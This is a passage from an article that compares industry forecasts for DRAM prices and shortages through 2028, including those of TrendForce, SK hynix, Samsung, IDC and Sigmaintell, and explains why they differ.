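Morales's headline, that TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028, is roughly right but easy to misread. A PC maker that signs a new contract in the spring of 2027 will probably pay more than it did at the end of 2026. Prices may stabilise only after that, at a record high. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that prices still rise when the increases get smaller.

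TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* mentions an analyst's prediction of a possible return to "pre-AI pricing", but warns readers not to get carried away. Such a return would take a larger drop than the 68% fall of 2021–2023. A repeat of that fall would leave the 8Gb DDR4 chip at $8.80, more than five times its price in April 2025. A 32 GB kit that costs $488 would fall to $156, compared with around $100 in early autumn 2025.

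Morales's headline also contrasts TrendForce's forecast with memory makers' claims that the shortage will last for years longer, but the makers are mostly talking about a shortage, and TrendForce's 2028 forecast is about prices. A shortage can continue while prices are flat if they are high enough to limit demand to what the makers can supply. This is probably what TrendForce means when it forecasts tight supply and flat prices for the same half-year.

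In November, TrendForce still agreed with its October forecast on scarcity but had become more moderate on prices. It expected a tight DRAM market for all of 2027, and its November release on PC makers' stocks even mentioned tentative plans to supply PCs with less DRAM. In July, it had expected prices to keep rising through 2027, and 3DNews' summary of the October report has the same forecast. By late November, TrendForce thought the increases could end around the middle of 2027.

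The October press summaries also reported that most of the new factory capacity would arrive around 2029, a year after TrendForce now expects prices to fall. Both could be right, because the shortage could end before most of the new factories are running. Suppose makers can supply 95 units in 2027 and customers want 100. If supply grows by 22% in 2028, about what Micron forecasts for the industry, and demand grows by 15%, makers will have 116 units to sell and customers will want 115. If demand grows by 25% instead, the shortage will get worse.

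### What do other forecasters expect?

Memory makers give the gloomiest forecasts for buyers. Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, reports that SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected the shortage to last until 2030. Kwak said this in July, on the day the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, when he had an obvious reason to want investors to expect years of high prices. The company's building plans are more cautious, because they let it delay buying machines if demand weakens.

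Samsung also expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028. TechRadar's *Samsung's latest report suggests the RAM crisis is only just getting started* quotes Jaejune Kim, an executive in its memory business, telling investors that it was "unlikely to see any increase in incremental supply through 2028". Samsung is expanding its own DRAM production, so he can't have meant that output won't grow. He may have meant that makers can't add more than they have already planned. Samsung was negotiating long-term agreements that summer, and customers are more likely to sign if they expect the shortage to last through 2028.

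Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave a shorter estimate of two or three more years of scarce AI hardware. His interests are mixed because Intel sells processors both for the servers that run AI agents and for PCs, and expensive memory reduces PC sales. His forecast is about AI hardware in general, so it's only indirect evidence about PC memory.

IDC expected the shortage to last beyond 2027 "in key segments". It argued in June that memory has stopped being an ordinary boom-and-bust business, because each new AI service adds permanently to demand. IDC also points out that the relief many in the industry had expected in 2026 never came. But its argument holds only if companies keep their AI services running and keep adding more, and IDC accepts that the conditions behind the price increases won't last indefinitely. It lists HBM, large server modules and flash for data centres as the scarcest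 products, not PC memory.

Counterpoint's forecast is close to TrendForce's. It expected smaller increases until the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year, perhaps a quarter earlier than TrendForce. The agreement is reassuring, but the two forecasts are probably not fully independent, since both firms get information from the same few memory makers and their customers.

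Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, disagreed more clearly. It expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, as makers add DRAM capacity and demand patterns shift, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. TrendForce had said in July that the gap would widen. Yet Sigmaintell expected the memory market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible pullback only in 2029. That could still fit TrendForce's forecast of lower prices in 2028, because revenue would rise by about 10% if makers shipped 22% more bits and prices fell by 10%.

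| Forecaster | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SK hynix, July | The worst year of the shortage | Shortage until 2030 |
| Samsung, summer | Worse than 2026 | Shortage through 2028 |
| IDC, June | Tight supply | Shortage beyond 2027 in key segments |
| Sigmaintell, September | Gap narrows significantly | Growth through 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
| Counterpoint, November | Stable prices around midyear | – |
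| TrendForce, November | Tight supply, prices possibly flat in the second half | Prices fall from early 2028 |

In November, the investment bank Goldman Sachs thought 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, yet sharply lowered its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix shares, according to a headline from 第一财经. Investors care about profits beyond the next year, and Goldman was cautious about 2028.

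The companies that profit from a shortage expect it to last longest. That's a reason to discount their dates, but they also know more about their own orders and factories than anyone else. Buyers' actions are a useful check, because buyers would like the shortage to end. EconoTimes relays a report from the Korean newspaper Maeil Business that Apple was close to a multiyear DRAM agreement with Samsung, starting in 2027. If the report is right, Apple takes the risk of scarcity beyond 2027 seriously. But the agreement could let the price follow the market, so it isn't strong evidence that Apple expects prices to stay high.

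### Why do the forecasts differ?

The biggest disagreement is over AI spending. A 10% cut in purchases of both HBM and RDIMMs would reduce total DRAM demand by about 5%, which might be enough to end the shortage TrendForce expects in 2027. A fairly ordinary change in a few companies' budgets could therefore make SK hynix's forecast badly wrong.

The cost of memory may limit AI spending. TrendForce expected memory to take up 68% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. That share is probably too high, but the bank Morgan Stanley also expected memory to take up more than half of the $1.2 trillion it forecast they would spend that year, according to another headline from 第一财经.

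The effect of the new export rules is harder to assess. TrendForce thought they could slow the growth of DRAM demand in Asia, but they would reduce total demand for memory only if they led to fewer AI servers worldwide. AI processors are scarce, so a company elsewhere will probably buy the ones that Chinese customers can't use, and it will need memory for them. A change in Nvidia's support for neoclouds could reduce demand more, because some of those companies might not be able to borrow enough without that support.

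Forecasts of supply differ less for 2027 than for 2028. TrendForce expects supply to grow strongly in 2028, in contrast to Samsung's warning. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the three big makers' combined capital spending will nearly quadruple between 2024 and 2027, according to TechRadar. Much of that money will produce chips only in 2028 or later, which makes a long shortage less likely unless AI demand keeps growing very quickly. EconoTimes reports that most of China's planned new capacity should be available within two years.

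Weak consumer demand matters most for PC memory. According to すまほん!!, TrendForce thought PC and phone makers had little room left to absorb higher prices. Spot buyers of consumer DRAM already preferred to use up their stocks, and the Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond were filling part of the gap that the big makers had left.

蘇 reported that the expected shortage encouraged PC makers to keep buying in late 2026. If they start to expect prices to level off and then fall, they could instead use up their stored memory and contract only for what they need that quarter.

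PC memory could also get cheaper before server memory does. In TrendForce's base scenario, the prices of all types of DRAM fall from early 2028, which doesn't rule out some falling sooner. PC DRAM could plausibly be one of them because PC makers have large stocks and weak sales. But for that to happen, it's likely that either server demand would have to weaken or PC makers would have to use up their stocks faster than memory makers could switch production.
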